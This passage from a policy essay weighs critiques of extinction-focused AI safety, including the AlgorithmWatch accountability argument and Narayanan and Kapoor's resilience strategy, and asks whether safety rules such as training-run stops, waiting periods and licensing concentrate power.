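AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit that investigates automated systems, thinks both sides of the extinction debate have made AI's arrival seem inevitable. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp 2025), it says it takes long-term risks seriously but rejects artificial general intelligence as the sole focus. It objects that talk of an inevitable superintelligence leads people to ask how to align it, when they should ask what kinds of AI they want and who should control them.

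Loi and colleagues also object that longtermists make every present concern, including human rights, look trivial by multiplying even a 1% chance of extinction by a nearly infinite number of future people. They point out that such a probability is a personal judgement, unlike the measured odds of a coin toss. This is a good argument against ranking all problems by one enormous number, but not against Jones's calculation, which supports substantial spending on AI safety while counting only people alive now. Uncertainty about the probability is also no reason to assume it is low.

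Loi and colleagues suggest that neglecting present harms could itself lead to catastrophe. Human rights violations might erode democracy, which would make it harder for societies to cooperate and leave them unable to deal with an existential threat. They consider this route to catastrophe about as plausible as misaligned AI, but admit that they would need research to show how far longtermists have neglected it. If they are right, people who fear extinction also have a reason to support rules on discrimination and surveillance.

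They are less convincing when they say that longtermist ethics suits companies because it focuses on risks that don't threaten their profits. This may have been fair when companies answered such concerns mainly with research grants, but a law that let officials stop a training run or block a release would cost them a great deal.

An earlier version of the accountability argument appeared on 30 May 2023, the same day as the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued that if the signatories thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the industry leaders among them should shut down their data centres at once. They argued that more urgent problems should come first if the signatories thought the danger was further off, and that people who misuse AI would be a threat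 long before AI acted on its own.

That challenge leaves out anyone who thought the danger was several years away and would take several years to prepare for. Still, Lazar and colleagues wanted institutions that would both reduce existing harms and be ready for new ones, and they doubted that a society unwilling to deal with its current problems would manage future ones. Mandatory audits and incident reports are attempts to build such institutions, and the coalition behind ARI's letter suggests that people with very different fears can support them.

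### Resilience

Narayanan later developed a fuller alternative with Kapoor in *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that policymakers, who can't know which forecast is right, should prefer measures that help in many possible futures. Their main strategy is resilience, which means improving a society's ability to prevent, absorb and recover from harm from any source. Their examples include protecting whistleblowers, tracking how people use AI and how it fails, and using AI to find software flaws before attackers do.

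Biological weapons show how this differs from controlling models. A government could try to stop dangerous models from spreading, or it could require companies that make DNA to check their customers and refuse suspicious orders. Checking orders works against any would-be attacker, including one who learned from textbooks, and it is worth doing even if AI turns out to be useless for making weapons. Narayanan and Kapoor think that restricting AI to a few trusted developers could even reduce resilience, because everyone would depend on the same few systems and a flaw in one could cause trouble everywhere.

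In November 2026 they and Rishi Bommasani extended the argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. But they think its effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change. They want institutions to reform, and call societal resilience the most neglected defence.

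Resilience is the easiest of these programmes to support without taking a view on extinction, but it has two weaknesses. First, no society can recover from extinction, so a resilient one must stop that disaster early, which may require some control over the models themselves. Second, defences take time. People had fixed only about 4% of the flaws on Anthropic's public list, although they knew about the rest. If AI improves faster than organisations can repair their software, limits on training may give them the time they need.

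### Do safety rules concentrate power?

The claim that safety rules give power to the protectors is strongest for a ban on superintelligence. Sanders's bill would create a department to police the industry, and an American ban alone would leave other countries free to continue. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, from the research institute Yudkowsky founded, makes the same point about monitoring only American developers. An effective ban would therefore need the kind of global authority that Thiel and Dean Ball fear. But superintelligence controlled by one company or government could be an even worse concentration of power.

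The power to stop a training run is also dangerous because a government could use it to punish companies it dislikes. Under Amodei's plan, an agency could stop a company from building a model before anyone had used it, and outsiders would have trouble judging whether the decision was fair. Amodei tries to limit this risk by asking for a defined administrative process meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Published standards and a right of appeal would help prevent abuse.

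The waiting period is less likely to protect the leading company. It applies to models that advance the frontier, so it mainly slows whoever is ahead and gives rivals time to catch up. A limit on how fast capabilities may grow could instead protect the leader, since rivals improving at the same maximum speed would not catch up.

Approval before release is a form of licensing, so it carries the usual risk of regulatory capture. But the White House already reviews models, so a critic has to compare the MONITOR Act with that review. A law with public criteria could leave officials with less discretion than they have now, while a vague one could make the present arrangement permanent.

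Companies can also gain power by weakening a rule. In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the then-current FRONTIER Act and thought it might make stopping a dangerous release legally harder than under existing law. This supports the suspicion that companies want rules that suit them, but here the danger was too little regulation. A month later, Lotz reports, Amodei argued that a federal law should mainly set a minimum standard and usually let states adopt stricter ones. Readers can judge his sincerity by which bills Anthropic supports next year.

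Testing and disclosure laws give officials information but little control. The main duties in California's law apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million. This exempts almost all start-ups, so the law doesn't fit the theory that safety rules shut out small competitors. Evaluators working inside AI companies would gain some influence, but they might grow too friendly with the companies, as bank examiners sometimes have with banks. Rotating the evaluators and letting several organisations compete for the work would reduce that risk.

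Liability spreads power among judges, juries and injured people, but it can still favour large companies, because one lawsuit could ruin a start-up that would have survived a modest safety rule. Rules on discrimination and fraud leave enforcement to many existing agencies and courts, though a small employer who buys a hiring program may have more trouble checking it for bias than its maker would.
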